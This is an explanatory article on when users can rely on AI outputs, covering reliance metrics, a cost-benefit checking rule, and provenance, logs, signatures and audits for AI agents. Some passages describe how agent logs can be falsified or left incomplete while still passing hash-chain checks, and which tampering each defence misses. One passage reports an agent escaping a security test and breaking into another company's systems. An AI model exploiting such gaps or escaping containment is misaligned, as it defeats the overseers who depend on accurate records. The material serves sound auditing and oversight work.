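# Trust in AI Systems: Provenance, Logs, Audits and When Users Can Rely on Outputs

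## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean for an AI system

Research on trust in AI systems is about when people can reasonably depend on what a deployed system produces or does. The older work grew out of psychologists' attempts to explain why operators of autopilots, alarms and factory controllers followed faulty machines and ignored sound ones. The newer work borrows from computer security and auditing, and concerns the records and inspections outsiders can use to check a system. The two have drawn closer because many AI systems are now agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools that, for example, send email or run code. An agent's actions have already taken effect by the time anyone reads its report of them.

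Take a purchasing manager who gives an AI assistant a 40-page supply contract and asks it to summarise the terms and email the summary to the finance director. A minute later a message appears: done. Before depending on that, the manager would need to know:

- whether the assistant read the signed contract or an earlier draft, and whether it read all of it;
- which clause stands behind each statement in the summary, and what the summary leaves out;
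- how often the assistant gets contracts of this kind wrong, and whether its errors tend to fall on trivia or on the liability cap;
- who received the email, and whether anything else left the firm with it;
- what else the assistant could have done with its access to the mailbox;
- who answers for a mistake, and how the manager can get it put right.

Alglave (2026) draws up a similar list in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* for a different task, in which a grandmother renews her passport through an AI interface. Some of its ten headings are technical, such as the requirements that the application reach only the passport office and that the system not quietly widen its own permissions. Others are hardly technical, such as a practical way to challenge a rejection, which a better model would not provide.

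### Three things that come apart

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system and accept the risk that it fails. Reliance is acting on the system's output. Trustworthiness is the property of a system that justifies depending on it for a stated use. The use must be stated because an assistant may deserve confidence on a one-page confidentiality agreement but none on a lease full of handwritten amendments.

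Trust, reliance and trustworthiness often go together, but they need not. The manager may trust the assistant but not rely on it because company rules forbid uploading contracts. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), note that operators who trust a machine and intend to use it may not have time to switch it on. They treat trust as an attitude in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and finally behaviour. In this model, a questionnaire about trust measures something two steps before behaviour.

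People can also rely on a system they don't trust. The manager might consider the assistant sloppy but send its summary out unread because the finance director is waiting. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who distrusts a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending but still bases sentences on it, for want of an alternative or to shift some of the responsibility. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in interviews with eight graduate students, who trusted their teaching assistants more than chatbots but used the chatbots more. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest why it happens. The students could use a chatbot at two in the morning and ask it stupid questions without anyone seeing, and greater accuracy would not change either advantage.

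Whether an AI system is trustworthy does not depend on whether people trust it. A whole department may trust an unreliable assistant because it writes fluently, while a well-tested one goes unused because the manager remembers problems with its predecessor. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) notes that people may also withhold trust from a sound system because they find its behaviour opaque.

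### The four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The manager over-relies on the summary by passing on a wrong termination date, and under-relies on it by discarding a summary with the right date and spending the afternoon rereading the contract. Which error is worse depends on the stakes and on how much work it takes to check.

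Simply counting good outcomes can mislead. If 90 of 100 summaries are right, a manager who accepts them all gets 90 good outcomes. A second manager who accepts 80 of the right summaries and only 2 of the wrong ones gets 88, counting the 8 wrong summaries rejected. The first manager scores higher without having judged anything. The useful measure here is discrimination, the difference between how often a user accepts right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. It is zero for the first manager and 69 percentage points for the second (89 percent minus 20 percent). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of accuracy scores, because people who merely comply with a good system also score well.

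There is a further snag. If the manager had already worked out that the notice period is 90 days, and the summary says 90 days, nobody has relied on anything. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (20 of the 22) therefore had people answer first, see the AI's answer, and then revise if they wished. Reliance becomes visible only where the two answers differ. A person may give up a wrong answer for right advice, or hold on to a right answer against wrong advice, and about half the studies scored people on exactly those two moves. For numerical answers, Eckhardt and colleagues give a graded measure called the weight of advice:

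(final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a manager guesses that a penalty clause could cost €10,000, reads €20,000 in the summary and settles on €15,000, the weight of advice is 0.5.

These measures suit AI systems that give advice better than those that act. Once an agent has sent an email, the user has no answer left to accept or reject, and has already relied on the agent by handing over the task. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cover this case by counting undesirable delegation as over-reliance, alongside the acceptance of wrong outputs, in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*.

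### Misuse, disuse and trust that matches capability

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls the two kinds of error "misuse", meaning over-reliance on automation, and "disuse", meaning neglect of it. The paper attributes much disuse to false alarms and to designers who forget how rare the real event is. Suppose an alarm sounds for 99 percent of real faults and 1 percent of healthy readings. If one reading in 10,000 is a real fault, about 100 false alarms sound for every true one, and an operator who learns to ignore the alarm is behaving sensibly. The paper uses "abuse" for cases where managers and designers automate a job without regard for what that leaves the human to do. An example would be a firm that dismisses its contracts clerk and has the manager click "approve" on 200 summaries a day.

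Lee and See open with accidents of both sorts. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in charge as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice a navigation fault for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See's proposal was that trust should match capability. Trust above what the system can do leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse. (They call the match "calibration", a word that research on language models reserves for agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.)

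Besides the right overall level of trust, Lee and See want trust to be sensitive, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and specific to particular functions and times. The manager might reasonably trust the assistant to find dates but not to interpret an indemnity clause, and might trust it less in the week after a software update. People who trust automation more can still be good at noticing when it fails. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, against 18.7 percent for low scorers.

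Campaigns to raise or lower trust in AI have the wrong goal. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk warnings on health chatbots, cites earlier work in which lower trust led people to avoid a system altogether instead of using it more selectively.

### Claims, evidence and someone to check

If trust should follow trustworthiness, people need some way to find out how trustworthy a system is. Alglave quotes a definition from the US standards institute NIST on which an entity counts as trustworthy only when sufficient evidence supports its claim to be trustworthy. This is stricter than ordinary usage, since a system could be sound without any evidence that it is, though its users would then be depending on luck. Engineering trustworthiness means producing a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and a way for somebody to check the evidence.

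"Our assistant is reliable" is too vague to check. A more useful claim might be that the assistant states the payment, liability and termination terms correctly at least 98 times in 100 on English supply contracts of up to 50 pages, and that it sends mail only to addresses the user has approved. The accuracy claim needs test results, preferably on contracts that the vendor did not pick. The mail claim needs a setting that blocks other addresses and a record of sent mail.

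The assistant's own message that it summarised the signed contract is not evidence of this kind, because the message also needs checking. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a true account and a gloss written to win approval can use the same words. He proposes that the agent state, for every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently: "I used the file of 3 March because the one of 1 March has no signatures." An agent could make that up too, but the manager can check it by opening the file of 1 March. The manager won't be able to verify some reasons, such as why a clause counts as a penalty under the governing law, but can still read them and pass them to a lawyer. Lumbroso supports the idea mainly with episodes from his own work, which he presents as illustrations, so it remains unclear whether it improves oversight in general.

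Three sources of evidence recur in this field: provenance, activity logs and third-party audits. Provenance is a record of where an output, file or claim came from and what was done to it. The manager could use it to learn which version of the contract the summary is based on. An activity log is a time-ordered record of what a system received, did and produced. It would show whether the assistant opened all 40 pages and where it sent the email. In a third-party audit, someone outside the organisation examines a system or its developer against stated criteria, which checks whether the vendor's general claims are accurate.

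The sources depend on one another. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" for the features of a system that make an audit possible, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and reports that developers often treat such documentation as optional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. A log's reliability also depends on what writes it. The harness, the software that runs an agent and calls its tools, usually writes the agent's log, so a fault there can corrupt both the action and the record of it. The mail provider's delivery record is independent of the harness, so it is better evidence of who received the summary.

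### Hashes and signatures

Records are of little use if anyone can alter them unnoticed, and two tools from cryptography help detect changes. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 64 characters. The same input always gives the same result, while a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the result begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that share a result. If the firm recorded the contract's hash on the day of signing, the manager can compare it with the hash of the file that the assistant read. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

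A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. A hash alone cannot, because anyone who swaps the file can calculate a new hash for it. The supplier has two linked keys, which are very long numbers, and publishes one while keeping the other private. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly this file. If someone later changes "payment within 30 days" to "60 days", the check fails. A valid signature does not show that the contract is fair or the summary accurate. It also cannot show who vouches for the file if a thief has copied the private key, or if the manager is mistaken about whose public key it is. Hashes can also link log entries so that later edits can be detected.

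### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting software. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out the main arguments. For Annette Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill. Katherine Hawley requires a commitment instead of goodwill. If a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed, because the shelf made no commitment. Karen Jones concludes that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents.

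Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this to AI and argues against a European Commission expert group's call for trustworthy AI. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its failures, but the system has no goodwill towards them and cannot be held responsible. Ryan argues that people therefore only rely on AI, and that calling this trust is harmful because it shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, so one could also argue that logs and audits are substitutes for trust.

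The usual reply is that institutions stand behind the machine, and Jones herself counts firms and government bodies among the things people can trust. DeBardeleben (2026) observes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the profession and the hospital, both backed by law. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) likewise says people trust an arrangement of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms, never an AI system alone. So the manager can trust the vendor in the full sense and rely on the assistant.

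DeBardeleben also shows a weakness in the reply. A scientist tempted to fudge a result knows that it could end their career, which acts as a deterrent. A model has no career to lose, so the consequences fall on the organisation, and only after the act, unless the organisation has turned its liability into controls that operate beforehand and evidence that survives for review. DeBardeleben's example is an OpenAI agent that escaped a security test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. Saying that the model "went rogue" would misplace the responsibility, which is a practical example of what Ryan worries about.

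The philosophers Simion and Kelp reply more boldly that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms, and that a device disposed to meet its norms is literally trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a tool can have obligations in the sense this argument needs, and this doubt seems reasonable. The dispute makes little practical difference. Paul Faulkner separates predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that things will go well, from a richer kind that others can betray. Engineers and psychologists who write about trust in AI mostly need the predictive kind, and whether a prediction is justified depends on the evidence, whatever we call the attitude. Ryan's point about responsibility also holds whichever term we use, which is why "who answers for a mistake" belongs on the manager's list.

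### The kinds of evidence

Theory and proof can show when it makes sense to accept an unchecked answer, but they rely on assumptions about error rates and stakes that may not hold in a real office. Tests of logs and of origin marks on images show which alterations an outsider can detect. Benchmarks measure how often a model is right, and whether its confidence scores match its accuracy, on questions chosen in advance. Checks of live products examine what users receive, though often from a version that the company soon replaces. Audits cover only what a company lets the auditors see. In experiments, and in clinical trials with physicians, researchers usually know which answers are wrong and can observe who accepts them. Usage data, surveys and failure reports describe ordinary use but miss errors that nobody noticed.

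## When it is reasonable to accept an answer without checking it

Whether to check an answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how much work the check takes. A manager who never checks an assistant's contract summaries will eventually send out a wrong termination date, but rereading every contract in full would make the summaries pointless.

### The checking rule

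Suppose the assistant states that the supplier must give 90 days' notice. Let p be the chance that this is right, given everything the manager can see, and let V be the value of acting on a right answer. Acting on a wrong one loses L. A check costs c and catches a wrong answer with probability d. After catching an error the manager falls back on something else, such as asking the firm's lawyer, and the fallback is worth u. The two policies then have these expected values:

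- accept unchecked: pV − (1 − p)L
- check first: pV + (1 − p)[d·u − (1 − d)L] − c

Subtracting the first from the second shows that checking pays when

(1 − p) · d · (L + u) > c

V drops out because the user accepts a right answer whether or not they check it. The left side is the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance that checking catches it and the gain from catching it.

Suppose a check catches 80 percent of errors (d = 0.8), a wrong notice period costs €1,000, the fallback is worth nothing and the check takes €15 of the manager's time. If p is 0.95, checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × €1,000 = €40 on average, so the manager should check. If p is 0.99, checking saves only €8, so the manager should accept the answer without checking. Checking breaks even when p is about 0.981.

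The stakes can matter more than the accuracy. If an error in a liability cap would cost €50,000, a check costing up to €400 is justified even at 99 percent accuracy. If an error in a minor detail would cost €100, only a check costing up to €4 is justified, even at 95 percent accuracy. So it makes more sense to decide clause by clause what to check than to make one decision for the whole summary. The chance of an error also depends on how much text is treated as one answer. If a summary makes 20 statements, each right 99 percent of the time and independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only 82 percent.

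Checks also go wrong in the other direction, when the manager misreads the clause and throws out a right answer. If this happens to a fraction f of right answers, each one loses the difference between V and u, and the condition becomes

(1 − p) · d · (L + u) > c + p · f · (V − u)

If V is €300 and p is 0.95, a check that rejects 5 percent of right answers has a full cost of about €29, which is less than the €40 it saves. If it rejects 10 percent, the full cost is €43.50, which is more than it saves.

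The user can also discard the answer unread. With these figures, and if checking never rejects a correct answer, discarding is best when p is below 0.43, checking is best from 0.43 to 0.981, and accepting unchecked is best above 0.981. If checking were impossible, accepting would be better than discarding only when p is above 0.77.

The rule's inputs are hard to estimate. A manager who never checks has no way to learn p, yet the rule counts only a check's effect on the current answer and leaves out what the manager learns about later ones. The value of d depends on the kind of check. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure may repeat the original misreading, whereas opening the clause provides evidence from outside the assistant. The loss L often falls on someone else. If the finance director bears the loss from a wrong date, a manager who counts only their own trouble will check too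 little.

### Accepting all or none

In the rule, p is the chance that a particular answer is right, and average accuracy is a poor substitute for it. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 95 percent are right. If the manager can't tell which are more likely to be wrong, p is 0.95 for each, and with the figures above the manager should check them all, for a net gain of €25,000. Suppose instead that the assistant marks 100 answers as doubtful, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. Then p falls to 0.60 for marked answers and rises to 0.989 for the rest. Checking a marked answer saves €320 on average, while checking an unmarked one saves less than €9. If the manager checks only the 100 marked answers, the net gain rises to €30,500, even though the manager acts on 18 wrong answers instead of 10.

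Without such a signal, and with checking too slow or too expensive, the user has only blunt policies left. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work this out for yes-or-no decisions such as granting a loan, where overruling a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. If the system's accuracy is a, and a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones accepts a share A of them, the expected accuracy of the final decisions is

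A · a + (1 − A) · (1 − a)

If a system is right 70 percent of the time, accepting all its recommendations leads to the correct decision 70 percent of the time, and rejecting them all does so 30 percent of the time. Accepting 70 percent of them without checking, to match the system's accuracy, gives only 58 percent (49 from accepting right answers and 9 from rejecting wrong ones). The share of correct decisions changes linearly with the share of recommendations accepted, so the best policy is always to accept all of them or none. For any system that is right more than half the time, that means accepting everything, including the errors.

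When a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains, the best policy can change from accepting every answer to discarding every answer. If a right answer is worth €300 (V) and a wrong one loses €1,000 (L), a user who cannot check should discard everything from a system that is right 70 percent of the time. Accepting only some answers, without knowing which are more likely to be right, never beats the better of these two policies.

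Accepting a wrong answer may have been the right decision if nothing visible distinguished it from a right one, so the error alone doesn't show over-reliance. Telling someone in that position to be more sceptical makes things worse, because they will reject right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. They need a check that takes less effort, or a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that when a system is right 90 percent of the time, anyone who overrules more than a fifth of its recommendations will be less accurate than the system alone, however well they choose which ones to overrule. At 70 percent accuracy, the limit is three fifths.

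A hypothetical example from the same paper shows how final accuracy can hide differences in which recommendations people accept. Users of a system that is correct 70 percent of the time start by accepting half its recommendations at random, and get half their decisions right. One kind of explanation leads them to accept only 30 percent of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to accept 90 percent, and the 10 percent they reject are all correct. Final accuracy is 60 percent in both cases, but discrimination is 43 percentage points in the first and minus 14 in the second.

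### Measuring selective reliance

For experiments in which people answer first and revise after seeing the advice, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, code the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns. In pattern 011, for instance, a physician starts out wrong, receives right advice and ends up right. Four of the patterns involve a disagreement in which one side is right, and these yield two ratios:

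| Measure | Cases it covers | Share it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reliance on AI | Person wrong at first, advice right | Person switches to the advice (011 rather than 010) |
| Relative reliance on self | Person right at first, advice wrong | Person keeps the first answer (101 rather than 100) |

Suppose a manager starts out wrong on 20 clauses where the assistant is right, and switches to the assistant's answer on 12 of them, so relative reliance on AI is 60 percent. On 8 other clauses, the manager starts out right and the assistant is wrong. The manager keeps the right answer on 6 of them, so relative reliance on self is 75 percent.

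Neither ratio means much alone. Somebody who always takes the advice scores 100 and 0, somebody who always ignores it scores 0 and 100, and somebody who switches at random 60 percent of the time scores about 60 and 40. Each pair adds up to about 100, so the excess over 100 measures how well a person tells the two kinds of disagreement apart. This manager's excess is 35 points.

A single-number score is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. The appropriate reliance score that Cabitza and colleagues propose divides the successes by all cases, including those where person and machine agreed from the start. When both were right, the case counts as a success only if the person's confidence went up. A physician might agree with the machine, correctly and with unchanged confidence, in 80 cases out of 100, and resolve the other 20, all disagreements, correctly. Both relative measures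 would be 100 percent, but the combined score would be 20 percent, and anything under 30 percent counts as poor in the paper's guide. A low score of this kind is therefore weak evidence that people misjudged the advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many people at work see the AI's answer together with the task and never form a separate judgement, and that asking for one, as the three-step design does, may anchor them to it. The design may therefore understate how readily people take advice in such settings. Eckhardt and colleagues also describe two simpler measures, the share of cases in which people agree with the AI and the share in which they switch to its answer. Like accuracy scores, both can be high when people merely comply with the AI.

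### How much a better user could gain

A person who scores poorly with AI help may be taking its advice too often overall, or taking it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definitions of reliance don't separate these two problems and so produce contradictions. For example, a person who does better with AI help than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet in several experiments with this result, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like relying on it too much.

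Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. Reliance here means the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer. The comparison uses four scores, illustrated here with a made-up example in which a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60 questions, and 50 of those shared answers are right. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right 25 times and the person 15 times.

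- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always using the AI's answer or always using the person's. Here the AI's answers give 50 + 25 = 75 right, against 65 for the person's.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the visible information always reveals who is right, it is 50 + 40 = 90.
- The person's actual score is 75. They went with the AI in 30 disagreements, 20 of them correctly, and kept their own answer in 10, 5 of them correctly.
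- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when it, too, must go with the AI exactly 30 times. It picks the 25 cases where the AI is right and 5 where it is wrong, and scores 85.

The person fell 15 answers short of the benchmark. Five of those are reliance loss, from accepting the AI's answer 30 times when 25 was the right number. The other ten are discrimination loss, from choosing the wrong 30 cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark (also 15 here), which gives one third and two thirds. Persuading this person to trust the AI less would recover at most a third of what they lost.

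Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with AI help, and suspected that explanations had led them to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers, so no explanation could have made the pairing much better than the AI alone.

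These results depend on how high the benchmark is. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the collected data as the whole truth about each question, so the ideal decision-maker effectively knew which answers were right. No real person could reach this benchmark, and using it tends to inflate the discrimination loss. The researchers report that they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar cases together.

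Guo et al. and Schoeffer et al. both compare users with an ideal user who studies every case, ignoring the time and money this takes. By that standard, the manager who leaves 900 unmarked answers unread has lost accuracy, even though reading them would have wasted money under the checking rule. A measured shortfall may therefore reflect poor judgement or a reasonable wish to save time, and accuracy data alone are not enough to tell which.

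### When two are better than one

People usually hope that human oversight will lead to complementary performance, where the person and system together do better than either alone. Guo and colleagues express this as a joint score above the baseline. Schoeffer and colleagues use a looser test that requires only that the person improve on the AI. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the person 80 percent and the two together 75 percent, the pairing passes the looser test, although the firm would do better without the AI.

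Two competent parties can achieve complementary performance only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 90 clauses in 100 right. If the manager is wrong on the same 10, choosing between their answers cannot raise the total above 90. If the manager would get all 10 right, the total could reach 100, but the manager would need a signal showing which 10 they are.

Requiring the manager and the AI system to be more accurate together than either is alone can also be too strict. A pairing that only matches the manager's accuracy may be well worth having if it takes a tenth of the time. One that is more accurate than both may still take more time or money than the extra accuracy is worth.

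### A formal account of justified reliance

Probabilities are helpful for a stream of similar answers, but less so when an agent is about to act on one particular record that may no longer apply. Alglave and Cousot (2026) give a mathematical account of this problem in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, using the grandmother from Alglave's earlier essay, whom they call Oma.

An agent helping Oma renew her passport checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The "ready" message is still in the agent's context (the material it works from at each step). The message is still true of the old draft, but acting on it now would be a mistake because the agent hasn't checked the edited one.

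Alglave and Cousot count a claim such as "this draft is ready" as reliable only if it has support at three levels. The first is accepted knowledge of the domain, here the rules for renewing a British passport and the facts of the case. The second is the set of sources the agent has selected, such as the picture record, the form record and Oma's confirmation. The third is the agent's context, which must contain or imply the message that states the claim. Each level must contain support for the claim and none for its opposite, so a claim with no evidence either way fails. The source must also support the specific claim. A link to a real government page does not show that the page is current or that the agent has read it correctly.

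Even a reliable claim does not license an action. The agent also needs evidence that no later event has made out of date, the right authority, and an action whose effect the rules permit. The two drafts compare like this:

| Requirement for marking the draft ready | First draft | Draft after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Passport rules and accepted facts establish readiness | Yes | No |
| Selected sources establish readiness | Yes | No |
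| Picture and form checks apply to this draft | Yes | No, the form check is out of date |
| Oma has confirmed this draft | Yes | No |
| The action affects the draft it names | Yes | Yes |

To proceed, the agent needs a new picture check, a new form check and a new confirmation from Oma. The test applies to each message, however reliable the model usually is. In the paper's example, a neural network given the same context can produce either a message that the first draft is ready or a message that the second is. The safeguard allows the first message and blocks the second.

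A summary can lose the evidence needed to support a claim. If the app reduces a sharp scan and a blurred scan of the old passport to the same thumbnail, the thumbnail shows that Oma sent a scan, but not whether the digits are readable. Alglave and Cousot prove that, for a fixed set of rules and relevant claims, there is a single most compressed representation that still gives the right answer about every one of those claims.

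Another of their theorems resembles the argument about accepting all or none. Suppose Oma edits the form and nothing records the edit. The safeguard then receives the same information as if she had left the form alone, so it must accept in both cases or refuse in both. A safeguard that never accepts wrongly has to refuse in both, so it also turns away good applications. More computation on the same record cannot help, because the safeguard needs a new observation, in this case from a service that detects edits.

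Alglave and Cousot tested a software version on eight invented cases, three valid and five invalid. The full set of checks got all eight right, while a simpler check of permissions and record-keeping let four of the five invalid cases through. In a separate timing test, the full check took a median of 93 millionths of a second on a record of 304 events, so c in the checking rule is close to zero once everything is in place. The test used only eight cases and no live AI model, so it cannot show how often the method would catch errors in use or how many sound actions it would block.

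Setting up the method takes the most work. Somebody has to write down the domain rules, decide what each message means, state which sources support which claims and set the policy on permissions. The method assumes all of this is correct, so a wrong passport rule yields a wrong application that passes every check. Passport forms suit the method because their requirements are explicit. Writing rules for whether a summary of an indemnity clause is fair would be much harder, so the manager has to go back to estimating p for that. The method also ignores probabilities and stakes, so it treats an unsettled €10 question like an unsettled €10 million one.

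The guarantee also depends on each recorded event matching what the component did. If the harness records a form check that never ran, the safeguard will accept the draft based on that false record.

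## What activity logs can prove about an AI system

A manager may need to check an activity log to find out where an AI agent emailed a contract summary three weeks earlier. Cryptography can show that nobody has changed the log since a certain moment. Showing that the log was accurate at that moment and covered everything the agent did is harder, and usually requires a second record that neither the agent nor its harness wrote.

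### What a log entry contains

An entry should describe one action in enough detail for someone to match it with other records of the same event. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm's agent emails a document to an outside address. The entry contains:

- an identifier, tx-19, that other systems can attach to their own records of this email;
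- the agent's name and version, and the user it acts for (Alvarez);
- the tool, and the arguments that determine its effect, here the recipient and a hash of the attachment;
- the permission that the agent relied on, called a grant, and the server that issued it;
- the time, 10:02:14 on 4 March 2026.

A draft internet standard for agent identity, dated September 2026, requires seven fields in an audit record. Zhao points out that these include the requested action but not its arguments, so recording "sent an email" without the recipient would meet the requirement.

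Logs should also record failures and human interventions. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 calls for logging error messages, retries, fallbacks, escalations and any steps taken by a person. Bengio and colleagues describe Google guidance that agent logs should also include inputs, outputs and, where feasible, the model's intermediate reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful as a record.

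### Making tampering visible

Suppose the contract assistant's log has three entries: it opened a file, wrote a summary and emailed the summary to the finance director. The file was an old draft, and somebody later edits entry 1 so that it names the signed contract. In an ordinary text file this leaves no trace. A hash chain makes it harder, because the logging software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

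- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
- h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

The edited entry no longer matches h₁. If the culprit replaces h₁ as well, h₂ stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain too. But the culprit can make the chain valid again by recalculating all the later hashes, which takes a computer an instant. The culprit can also delete entry 3 from the end, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

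If the logging software also signs each hash, only the holder of the private key can produce a valid replacement. When the harness writes the log, it usually holds the key, so the signature doesn't protect against tampering by the harness.

The operator then gives a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to another party, such as the customer or a public timestamping service. If the operator rewrites any of the three entries or drops the last one, the chain no longer produces the h₃ that the other party holds. Entries added after the latest checkpoint are unprotected, so with hourly checkpoints the operator can rewrite up to an hour of activity. An operator could also keep two chains and show them to different customers, who would find out only by comparing their checkpoints.

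*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that uses a Merkle tree to make checking a single entry in a long log faster. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record is among 100,000 under a signed root, the operator needs to supply only 17 other hashes. On an Apple M4 Pro, sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one record against the root took about 4 millionths of a second. The prototype also gives the calling program a signed receipt for each decision. A customer who keeps the receipts can later demand the matching records, and an operator who has deleted one will not be able to produce it.

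None of this shows which program did the logging. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's administrator cannot alter, and can sign a statement containing the program's hash. This is called attestation. If the logger runs there and its signing key never leaves, an outsider can check that the expected version of the logger signed the entries. The outsider still has to trust the chip's maker, and the expected logger will still record any false input it receives. Beshane's prototype does not include such hardware, so, as Beshane notes, its signatures do not prove that the model or the policy program ran as described.

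| Addition | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Edits and deletions by someone who does not recalculate the later hashes | A fully recalculated chain, or a missing end |
| Signatures | Rewriting by someone without the key | Rewriting by the key's holder |
| Checkpoint held by another party | Any change to entries before the checkpoint | Changes since the last checkpoint |
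| Attested hardware | A modified or substituted logging program | False input, and actions that never reach the logger |

### Unchanged, complete and true

A log has integrity if nobody has changed it, completeness if it contains every event it should, and truth if the events happened as described. The contract assistant's log might be unchanged since Tuesday but omit a second email to an unknown address. It might also record that the assistant read all 40 pages when it read only 31. Similarly, financial auditors check separately whether recorded transactions happened and whether every transaction is in the books.

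"Log integrity" can mean different things. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, follows an older standard in defining integrity as accuracy and completeness. A hash chain can reveal later changes to log entries, but it doesn't ensure that the log was accurate or complete to begin with. A buyer whose vendor promises "log integrity" should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

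Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a log can pass an integrity check even when its contents are false. They added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a harness for coding agents. In 14 runs they made aider leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its own check in all 28 runs. This was inevitable, because aider calculated the hashes from text that was already false, but the demonstration is useful to anyone whose vendor offers a hash chain as proof of what an agent did.

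Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but the saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had dropped calls in this way, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. Every sentence in those records is true, and each record looks complete. Of 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with an outside account, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

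### Turning a promise into an auditable claim

No log can settle whether "our agent is safe". Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict from those records.

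The scheme comes from accountancy, where a practitioner checks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained before accepting an assignment. Zhao leaves out other parts of professional practice, including sampling and the auditor's independence.

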